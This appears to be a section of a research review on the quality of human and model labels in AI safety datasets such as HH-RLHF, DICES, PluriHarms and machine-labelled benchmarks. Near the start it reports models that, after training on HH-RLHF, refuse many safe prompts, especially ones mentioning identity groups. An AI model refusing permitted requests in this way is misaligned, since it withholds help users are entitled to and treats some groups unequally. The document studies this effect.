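| | Without identity terms | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| | All of HH-RLHF | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| | Without identity terms | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| | All of HH-RLHF | 62.5% | 26.0% |
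| | Without identity terms | 59.3% | 21.4% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. In a second test, the team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

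Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts in two of the three models. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the filtering also changed the size and content of the training data. The refusal counts are also inflated, because a program counted any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which could include apologies for not understanding the question. Models may have learned to apologise this way from the failed answers that crowdworkers preferred to harmful ones. Larger current models, which learn from many other sources, may not show gaps of the same size.

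### An audit of the HH-RLHF test labels

A faulty test label penalises a model for giving the better answer. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for such labels by checking whether each one fits the labels on similar conversations. For every pair, the team, which is based at Google, found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. An open model, Qwen3.5-9B, then read the conversation with both answers and estimated how likely it was that a person had preferred the answer marked as chosen. It repeated the estimate after seeing each of the 15 neighbours, with its label, as an example. The effect of neighbour $j$ on pair $i$ is

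$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid \text{example } j,\, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the conversation with its two answers and $y_i$ is the recorded choice. The team averaged this over the 15 neighbours and standardised the result:

$$A_i = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages among the pair and its neighbours. A very low score means that the examples made the recorded choice look less plausible. A very high score usually means that the choice looked implausible at first and less implausible with the examples. Song and colleagues flagged the 450 of 8,552 pairs whose scores were furthest from the median in either direction.

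They then showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged pair alongside the neighbour that contradicted it most, and asked whether either label was objectively wrong. In one example, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The chosen answer suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected one suggests taking a bus or a taxi.

Gemini returned 448 usable verdicts and judged at least one label wrong in 172 cases. Both labels in a case could be wrong, so these cases yielded 191 different faulty pairs. Some of the 191 were neighbours that the method had not flagged, so the figure is not a share of the 450 flagged pairs. Gemini judged 31.5% of the flagged pairs to be faulty, about 1.7 times the 18.4% rate among randomly selected test pairs.

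The rate for random pairs matters more for judging the dataset's quality. If Gemini is right, about 1,570 of the 8,552 test labels are wrong, and the 191 are only the ones a limited search found.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the same cases. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, including 20 that Gemini had missed, and all three confirmed 38 of these. Each pair of models agreed in 60% to 68% of cases. Given how often each model found a fault, chance alone would produce agreement in 53% to 57%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.3 at most.

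Gemini found a fault in 38.4% of cases and Claude in 25.2%, and Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to Claude being stricter about what counts as a fault. If that were the only difference, Gemini would also have faulted every case that Claude did, and the two would have agreed about 87% of the time. They agreed less often than that, so they also disagreed about which labels were wrong.

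The team applied the same method to the training data, where Gemini confirmed 3,873 faulty pairs. They then used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on several versions of the dataset, including a repaired one in which they had reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs. A model trained on the repaired version ranked the two answers in the same order as the label in 68.96% of the original test pairs, compared with 68.45% for a model trained on the uncleaned data. Another run on repaired data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%.

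The team had also reversed 142 test labels based on Gemini's verdicts. The model trained on uncleaned data got 98 of these right, and the one trained on repaired data got 100. Deleting 8,344 flagged training pairs without having Gemini check them gave 103. The team also continued training one partly trained model five times on each version of the data. Accuracy on the 142 labels was then 71.9% with the repaired data and 68.3% with the uncleaned data, but the repaired data raised accuracy on the whole corrected test by only 0.15 percentage points. These scores measure agreement with preference labels, so they don't show whether the repairs made the model less likely to give harmful answers.

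### Why the estimates differ

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, that 38.97% of HH-RLHF is noisy. The team used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. There are exactly twice as many samples as training pairs, so the team apparently split each pair and treated the chosen answer as good and the rejected one as bad.

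This would turn comparative labels into absolute ones. When both answers are good, the rejected one would be labelled "bad", and the program could flag it even though the crowdworker made no mistake. The paper's other estimates fit this explanation. They are low for three datasets with scores or grades for individual answers: 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 6.09% for UltraFeedback. For SHP, which consists of comparisons like HH-RLHF, the estimate is 47.77%. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

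| Audit of HH-RLHF | Result | Percentage of what | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 43.7% harmful | Sampled chosen answers, harmless part | The researchers |
| Kumar and colleagues | 92.0% unsuitable | Pairs with a single exchange | GPT-4o-mini |
| Song and colleagues | 18.4% at fault | Random test pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Song and colleagues | 31.5% at fault | Flagged test pairs | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
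| Pan and colleagues | 38.97% noisy | Apparently single answers | Cleanlab |

Some labels are outright errors, and the drunk-driving example is hard to defend. Others are ambiguous, because a crowdworker who saw two equally bad answers still had to pick one. The audits also count different kinds of fault. In the breakdown above, only 1.8% of the HH-RLHF pairs that Kumar and colleagues examined had labels favouring an unsafe answer over a safe one. Gemini's 18.4% is about ten times as high partly because it also includes invented facts, needless evasion and answers that break off mid-sentence.

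The standard for a correct label has also changed. Song and colleagues told Gemini to rank harmlessness above helpfulness, but the crowdworkers on the helpful part were told to pick the more helpful answer, so a label that followed the 2022 instructions could count as an error in 2026. Crowdworkers on the harmless part had no definition of harm to follow, so it is often unclear which label their instructions called for. Some of the other apparent errors reflect disagreement between models and people, or differences of opinion among people, which a single label per pair cannot show.

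### When the referee is a model

A model's judgements are more useful for comparing groups of labels than for estimating how many labels are wrong. If Gemini judges too many labels wrong, it will do so for both flagged and random pairs, so the difference between 31.5% and 18.4% still suggests that the flagging works. But 18.4% would then be an overestimate of the error rate among random pairs.

Song and colleagues checked whether Gemini's verdicts were consistent. Gemini repeated its verdict in 90 of 99 cases from the training data, and the order of the two pairs made no clear difference. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the team collected no new human labels.

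Support from other models is weaker evidence than it looks. Three models that took no part in the verdicts preferred the rejected answer in about 37% of all test pairs, 73% to 83% of the errors Gemini confirmed, and 53% to 61% of the flagged pairs Gemini cleared. Part of the increase over 37% therefore comes from the flagging, which relied on a model's judgement of what was plausible. Song and colleagues acknowledge that models may also agree because they share assumptions.

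After training on the uncleaned data, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the two answers in the same order as the label in 41% of the pairs that Gemini had called faulty, compared with 71% of the pairs in a clean sample. The suspect labels evidently conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data, but so would labels that reflect a minority opinion among crowdworkers.

A model can therefore pick out labels for people to recheck, which is useful in a set of 160,800. To estimate an error rate, people would need to re-label a random sample under the original instructions, without seeing the old labels or the model's output. If the error rate were near 18%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate, not counting any mistakes by the new labellers.

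## Experiments in which many people rate the same conversation

Each item usually gets three to five labels, too few to show whether a single rater who disagrees with the others was careless or holds a view that much of the public shares. Researchers at Google tried to distinguish these cases by having dozens of people rate the same conversations.

### Forty raters per conversation

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) used 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. For each conversation, 40 raters from a pool of 96 in India and the United States judged the last reply, answering "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" on 24 characteristics related to harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. Four months later, the researchers repeated the exercise with 96 raters, 19 of whom had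 taken part before.

The raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A small panel would often fail to show such a split. If 25 of 40 raters say "safe" and 15 say "unsafe", three raters drawn at random will have an "unsafe" majority 31% of the time, and five raters 26%. If the 40 split exactly in half, three raters will still be unanimous 23% of the time, so the conversation will look like an easy case.

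Individual raters were not very consistent either. Of the 19 who returned, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The average rater answered about 10,300 questions per round, so ten contradictions are trivial, but 3,199 is nearly a third of that total. Aroyo and colleagues compared the two rounds only for these 19 people, so we don't know how many of the 990 majority labels would have changed. That number matters more to a developer who relies on the labels.

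Raters in India disagreed with one another more than raters in the US did. Converting the paper's distance measure into a number of questions gives a difference of about one of the 24 questions between two US raters and just over two between two Indian raters. Women's answers were also more alike than men's. But disagreement was highest among Indian men in one recruitment pool, which had only 12 Indian raters in total, so a few unusual people may account for much of the difference.

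### The DICES datasets

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released these ratings in *DICES Dataset*, together with a second, more carefully balanced set. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. The first set, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of its 990 conversations. For the second, DICES-350, each of 123 people in the US rated the same 350 conversations, which were up to five turns long. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups.

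Raters in DICES-350 answered 16 safety questions under five headings: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict counted as unsafe. A rater who objected only to a product endorsement therefore counted the same as one who saw incitement to violence. Each extra question also gives raters another chance to mark a conversation unsafe.

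The team then looked for careless raters. The median time per conversation was 120 seconds, and the team noted how often each person took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. It also looked for people who gave every conversation the same label. It removed 19 raters, leaving 104 ratings per conversation and 36,400 in all. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

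These removals changed the make-up of the pool. Judging by the published counts, the team removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same data, lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign. Filtering on that basis risks removing the minority opinions that the study set out to find, though the team inspected each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone.

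A trust and safety expert also labelled every conversation in DICES-350, and five others checked the labels. The ordinary raters' majority verdict differed from the expert's on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A typical dataset has only one of these two labels, so nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

### A label that depends on who is in the pool

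Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES-350. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 35 called the conversation safe, 61 called it unsafe, and 8 were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

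Suppose a developer recruits only from these two groups, and that each group's share of "unsafe" votes stays the same:

| Pool | Calculation | Share saying unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 80% White, 20% Black | 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 70% | 43% |
| 40% White, 60% Black | 0.4 × 36% + 0.6 × 70% | 56% |

The majority label flips once Black raters make up more than about 41% of the pool, even though no rater has changed their mind or made a mistake.

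The example shows how recruitment can determine a label, but its numbers are imprecise. With groups this small, the 34-point gap is uncertain by about 27 points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{25} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{23}} \approx 0.27$$

The true gap could be as small as 7 points or as large as 61. Each of the two pool results is uncertain by roughly 15 points, so the true value of either could be on the other side of 50%. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations chance alone would probably produce a few gaps this large. A study would need about 170 raters in each group to measure such a gap to within 10 points.

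### How multilevel models treat small and overlapping groups

Comparing groups one conversation at a time wastes most of the data. Pooling all the ratings wrongly treats 350 ratings from one strict person as independent opinions. Raters also belong to several groups at once, so an apparent effect of ethnicity may be an effect of age.

A multilevel model deals with this by giving each rater and each conversation a separate term. In the simplest version that Homan and colleagues used, the rating that person $i$ gives conversation $j$ is

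$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \alpha + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how strict the rater is, $\gamma_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to everyone, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. Each $X$ is 1 if the rater belongs to a certain group and 0 if not, and each $\beta$ is the effect of belonging to it. Because the model estimates all the effects together, it can separate age from ethnicity as long as the pool contains enough combinations of the two. Extra terms for combinations, such as South Asian women, allow the effect of gender to differ between ethnic groups.

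The model handles sparse data by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. In a simplified case, the estimate for one rater is

$$\hat{\theta} = w\,\bar{y} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of conversations the rater called unsafe, $\mu$ is the average for all raters, $n$ is the number of conversations rated, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single rating and $\tau^2$ is the variance between raters. Suppose $\mu$ is 40%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and $\tau^2$ is 0.01. A rater who called 60% of 25 conversations unsafe gets an estimate of 50%, halfway between 60% and the average. A rater who called 60% of 350 conversations unsafe gets an estimate of 59%.

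Homan and colleagues applied this pull to raters and conversations. They made only weak assumptions about the size of demographic effects, so having few raters in a group mainly widens the uncertainty in its estimate. Their data had 252 raters and 1,340 conversations but only 10 Indigenous raters, and collecting hundreds of ratings from each doesn't increase the number of people sampled. Indigenous raters without a college education had an estimated 3.12 times the odds of calling content unsafe, compared with White raters. The 95% range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference, though Homan and colleagues call the result "staggering".

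Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. The findings on age are unusable as published because they contradict each other. The results section links each older generation to 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but the discussion section describes younger raters as more likely to say "unsafe".

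### Ratings of images

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. The images came from a public challenge to find innocent-sounding prompts that yield harmful pictures. The 630 raters were spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. About 32 of them gave each image two scores from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), one for harm to themselves and one for harm to other people.

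Women's average score for harm to themselves was 1.08 and men's was 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. These differences are statistically reliable, but the groups overlap heavily. A randomly chosen woman has about a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, and a Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater. For the youngest and oldest generations the figure is 50.3%, very close to the 50% expected if there were no difference.

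Experts and ordinary raters disagreed in the opposite direction from those in DICES-350. About a quarter of the images were judged safe by most experts but unsafe by the wider pool, especially images involving stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because pictures are more ambiguous than text. Their selection of images probably contributed, because they gave priority to images on which the experts disagreed with one another or with the person who had submitted the image as harmful. Experts had judged only about a quarter of the resulting sample unsafe, compared with just over half of the original collection, so raters had many more chances to call an image unsafe when experts had called it safe than the reverse.

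*Just a strange pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), examines 5,372 comments that 637 annotators wrote about 1,000 images from the same challenge. Some annotators treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others saw a technical flaw. Some judged the prompt, although the instructions emphasised the image. One image showed a man covered in red paint. Annotators who saw blood considered it violent, while those who accepted the prompt's explanation considered it harmless. So part of the disagreement in such studies comes from people judging different things.

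Every group thought the images would harm others more than themselves, but the gap was smaller for women than for men and smaller for Black annotators than for White ones. To test whether women were reacting to pictures of women, Wang and colleagues left out 350 sexual and gender-related images, but the difference between men and women hardly changed. Removing 200 images about race and nationality made no real difference to the ethnic comparison.

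The two image studies share most of their researchers, the same 30 groups and the same source of images, so they don't independently confirm each other. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents a related dataset, DIVE, which developers can use to adapt image models to different views of safety.

### Personal traits and countries

PRISM has the widest geographical range of these projects. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants chose the topics, and up to four models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

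Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM can't show directly whether people of two nationalities would judge the same answer differently. If Kenyans gave lower scores than Britons, it might be because they asked harder questions. Participants' answers to the survey they completed beforehand are easier to compare. They largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinions varied widely on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54. Although PRISM's participants come from many countries, they are not a representative sample of the world's population, because they are more White, Western and educated.

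*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) again had every participant rate the same items. A model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous. A program then selected 150 prompts, mostly borderline ones, and 100 people each rated all 150 for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. They also completed questionnaires on their values, empathy, politics and experience of online abuse.

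Features of the prompts accounted for 27% of the variation in harm ratings, while raters' personal traits accounted for 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. People who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher harm ratings. Men, more educated people and liberals gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income, religiosity and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

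| Comparison | Homan and colleagues, chatbot conversations | Rastogi and colleagues, images | Li and colleagues, written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Depends on ethnicity | Women report more harm | Women report more harm |
| Black and White raters | No clear difference on average | Black raters report more harm | Ethnicity not a predictor on its own |
| Education | Matters only for Indigenous raters | Not examined | More educated people report less harm |

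The most consistent result is that women report somewhat more harm than men, though not in every ethnic group. Differences between ethnic groups depend on the material. They can be large for a conversation about lynching but almost disappear in an average over hundreds of conversations. Politics also matters more for some labels than for others. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, political ideology was moderately associated with labelling a post as speculation (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the association between party affiliation and the label "conspiracy" was only 0.07.

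### When people disagree with themselves

All these comparisons assume that a rating reflects a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or changed their answers when the wording changed. They looked in PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where one person had rated two very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

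In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as cases where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. A simpler explanation for some of them may be that PRISM participants saw several answers side by side and scored a bland greeting higher when the others were worse. Kirk and colleagues themselves warned that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings.

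The figure for PluriHarms is higher, at 240 of 673 (35.7%), but harder to interpret. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so different scores were appropriate. The three equivalent pairs are a better test. On these, 29.2% of the comparisons differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. (The paper's totals also conflict: its detailed breakdown implies 368 differences above 15 points, not 240.)

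In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, so inconsistency biased the ratings instead of averaging out. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, or about 28 of the 150. Demographic and psychological traits did not predict who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by selecting annotators on those traits.

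It is uncertain whether the filtered labels are better. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will rarely contradict an earlier rating by 15 points, so the filter may favour strict annotators over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves a trained model.

### Disagreement as error

Many developers assume there is a correct answer and treat disagreement between raters as error. Their task is then to recover that answer from imperfect labels, and there are three main ways to do it.

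The first is to estimate how accurate each annotator is. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. A computer starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote, and counts how often each annotator departs from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and says "unsafe", while two who are right 60% of the time say "safe". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds of "unsafe" are

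$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

The probability of "unsafe" is therefore 80%, although most annotators said "safe". This method works well when some people are careless and the others make independent mistakes, but badly when a minority shares an opinion. If Black raters regularly see a danger that most others miss, the method will treat their agreement as a series of errors and give their ratings less weight.

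Clearer rules can prevent disagreement. The image annotators who judged the prompt instead of the picture needed better instructions rather than a more sophisticated way of combining their votes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues for long, precise definitions. When three people judged whether users had harmful intentions in conversations about non-violent crime, they failed to agree in 301 cases per 1,000. Three AI models that had read the detailed rules failed to agree in 84. For harassment the figures were much closer, at 43 for the people and 38 for the models. This compares people with models, so it doesn't prove that people would agree more if they had longer rules. And where people differ over values, annotators who follow a rule agree because they are applying the rule-writer's opinion.

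The case for expert review is strongest where ordinary people lack the knowledge to recognise a danger, as with the answers about suicide that MLCommons sent to psychiatric experts. Experts can also enforce a company's policy consistently. But the experts in DICES-350 were the people who write the rating guidelines, and they disagreed with the other raters on 34% of conversations, which shows that the policy and public opinion differ. A developer who wants to know whether users will feel harmed needs ratings from the public. The image study suggests that experts can also miss stereotypes that many other people notice.

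### Disagreement as information

Aroyo, Homan and their colleagues argue instead that disagreement can reveal whom a model would harm, and that a single label discards this information. The simplest response is to publish every rating along with some facts about the rater, as DICES does, so that later researchers can combine the ratings in other ways. *AltRA-Test* (2026) used DICES-350 to test whether AI models could stand in for human annotators. Four models passed when the test pooled all the raters. When it examined each demographic group separately, which would have been impossible with majority labels alone, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latine raters.

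Collecting many ratings per conversation is expensive. The 36,400 ratings in DICES-350 would have been enough to label about 12,000 conversations three times each. Detailed profiles also make raters easier to identify. Homan and colleagues merged several small ethnic groups for that reason, which limits what anyone can learn about those groups. A complete record also includes careless answers.

Soft labels keep the proportions of the votes but not the identities of the voters. For the lynching conversation, the soft label would be 59% unsafe, 34% safe and 8% unsure. In training, the penalty is

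$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of raters who chose label $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is lowest when the two match, so the model learns to be uncertain where people are divided. A majority label would train it towards complete certainty that the conversation is unsafe. The advantage is greatest for safety classifiers, because a developer can send contested cases to a person and block the clear ones automatically.

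But a soft label needs many raters. With five raters, a share of about 60% has a margin of error of more than 40 points either way, and with 100 the margin is about 10. A soft label also doesn't show why the raters disagreed. The same 59% could come from two firmly opposed groups or from a hundred people who are all unsure, and in the second case the model would learn to reproduce their guesses.

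Developers can also weight the votes by group, either to match each group's share of the population or to give extra weight to the people the content targets. The case for extra weight is strongest when those people know something others don't, such as the meaning of a slur or the history behind a threat. Even an ordinary majority vote weights groups, by how many of their members happened to sign up.

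Weighting magnifies chance differences in small samples. It also treats groups as more uniform than they are. For example, seven of the 23 Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe, and nine of the 25 White raters did. In PluriHarms, personal traits explained so little of the variation that weighting by them would not address most of the disagreement. Someone also has to choose the groups and the weights, and rating data cannot settle which to use.

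Researchers could test the two views of disagreement by showing people some of the same items again, since careless answers will often change but firm opinions should not. In DICES-350 each person rated each conversation once, so the data can't separate careless answers from firm opinions. Repeating 35 of the 350 conversations would have added only 10% to the work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small checks of this kind, but point out that they miss annotators who misunderstand the question in the same way every time. To detect that, researchers have to ask people why they chose their labels.

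## AI models as labellers, compared with people

A model can label a million items and explain each label, which few teams could pay people to do. Developers therefore increasingly give models work that crowdworkers used to do. Whether the models' labels are as good as people's depends on how often models are wrong, and on whether different models are wrong about the same items.

### From Constitutional AI to datasets labelled by models

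Bai and colleagues at Anthropic popularised the use of AI models as labellers in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a model a list of written principles, which they called a constitution. The model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers to follow the principles, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels about harm when training a reward model, but people still labelled helpfulness.

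In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google trained one chatbot with human labels about harm and another with labels from a model. Human raters judged 76% of the answers from the chatbot trained with human labels to be harmless, compared with 88% for the one trained with model labels. The human labels came from HH-RLHF, so part of the gap may reflect faults in that dataset.

By 2026, models supplied most of the labels for several new safety datasets, some with more than a million items. People mainly checked samples and settled disputes.

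### How BabelSafe and DT-Guard label their data

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 51,000 items in 13 language settings. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, each in its original language. Models then wrote requests that break a rule and similar requests that comply with it, along with safe and unsafe answers.

The team shows each item, along with the rule it concerns, to five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2). Each model gives a one-word answer of "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". The team labels an item "safe" or "unsafe" if at least four models give that answer, and discards the rest.

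People then checked a sample of 1,040 items, with ten native or primary speakers of the language judging each one against the same rule. Their individual judgements matched the label 81.6% of the time overall, 88.1% for simple requests, 82.8% for requests disguised as professional enquiries or designed to trick a classifier, and 72.6% for answers. The majority vote of the ten people matched the label for 82.7% of the answers. For the rest, most people disagreed with the label or the vote was tied.

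The team deliberately made the answers borderline, which explains some of the disagreement. But the sample contained only items on which at least four models had already agreed, so these should have been among the easiest labels to confirm. GPT-5 also rewrote 1,000 unsafe answers into safe ones and then cast one of the five votes on whether the rewritten answers were safe.

In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a safety classifier from the Chinese company Ant Group. They started with 1,918,565 items from existing datasets, which had been built under different rules. They had the model GLM-5.1 write out its reasoning for each item, then state the user's intent, the type of risk and a safety label. They then handled each item according to whether its new label matched the original one.

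| GLM-5.1's label | Next step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original | None | The team keeps the item |
| Differs, and three further runs agree with one another | An expert checks the new label | The team keeps the item if the expert confirms the label and removes it if not |
| Differs, and three further runs are split | None | The team keeps the item as "Borderline" |

This left 1,121,574 items, or 58% of the original pool. The paper describes removing items at this stage only when an expert rejects the new label. Experts are unlikely to have rejected almost 800,000 items individually, so another filter probably accounts for most of the loss. The team then balanced the types of risk and the safety labels, which reduced the set to 811,897.

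The first row is the weak point of this procedure, because nobody checks an item again if GLM-5.1 makes the same mistake as the original labeller. The three further runs don't help much, since the model will repeat any systematic error each time.

For SingProbe, also from Ant Group, a model first checks existing labels, and several open models then label the doubtful cases repeatedly. The team discards an item if the models cannot agree on whether it is safe, but sends some disputes about the type of risk to a reviewer (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). When a model has written the text, a different model checks the label, which avoids GPT-5's double role in BabelSafe.

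*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, uses one model to write a label and an explanation, and a more capable model to check both. The team also removed some of the items whose label had changed between safe and unsafe, about 10% of the data. DT-Guard would have tried to correct such items. Removing them makes the data more consistent, but may also discard items where the new label had corrected an old mistake.

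*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives people a larger role. For 37,660 answers to Chinese prompts, three models vote and a fourth reviews any disagreement. Three safety experts then inspect 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of those split two to one, and 80% of those where all three models differ. The experts' decision overrides the models'. Inspecting unanimous cases can reveal mistakes that all the models share, but the experts correct only the cases they see.

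### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that five AI labellers are each right 90% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Under BabelSafe's rule, the chance that at least four agree on the right label is

$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 = 0.9185$$

and the chance that at least four agree on the wrong one is

$$0.1^5 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 = 0.00046$$

The rule therefore keeps about 92% of items, and only about 0.05% of the labels it keeps are wrong. If the five labellers always make the same mistakes, the rule keeps everything and 10% of the labels are wrong, so the extra four labellers add nothing.

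Real cases fall between these extremes, partly because some items are harder than others. If a fifth of items are hard, and each labeller is right on 98% of easy items and 58% of hard ones, average accuracy is still 90%.

| Five labellers, each 90% accurate on average | Items kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, all items equally hard | 92% | 0.05% |
| Independent mistakes, but a fifth of items are hard | 88% | 2.4% |
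| Identical mistakes | 100% | 10% |

In the middle row, a difference in difficulty is enough to raise the error rate almost fiftyfold, even though no labeller's mistake influences another's.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

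*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

These studies measure whether models choose the same wrong option. When the only labels are safe and unsafe, two models that are both wrong about an item always give it the same label. For safety data, the important question is therefore whether models are wrong about the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this directly.

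Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model counted as wrong if it differed from their most common answer. A formula from survey research converts the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

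Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes, and five were already equivalent to 1.96. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

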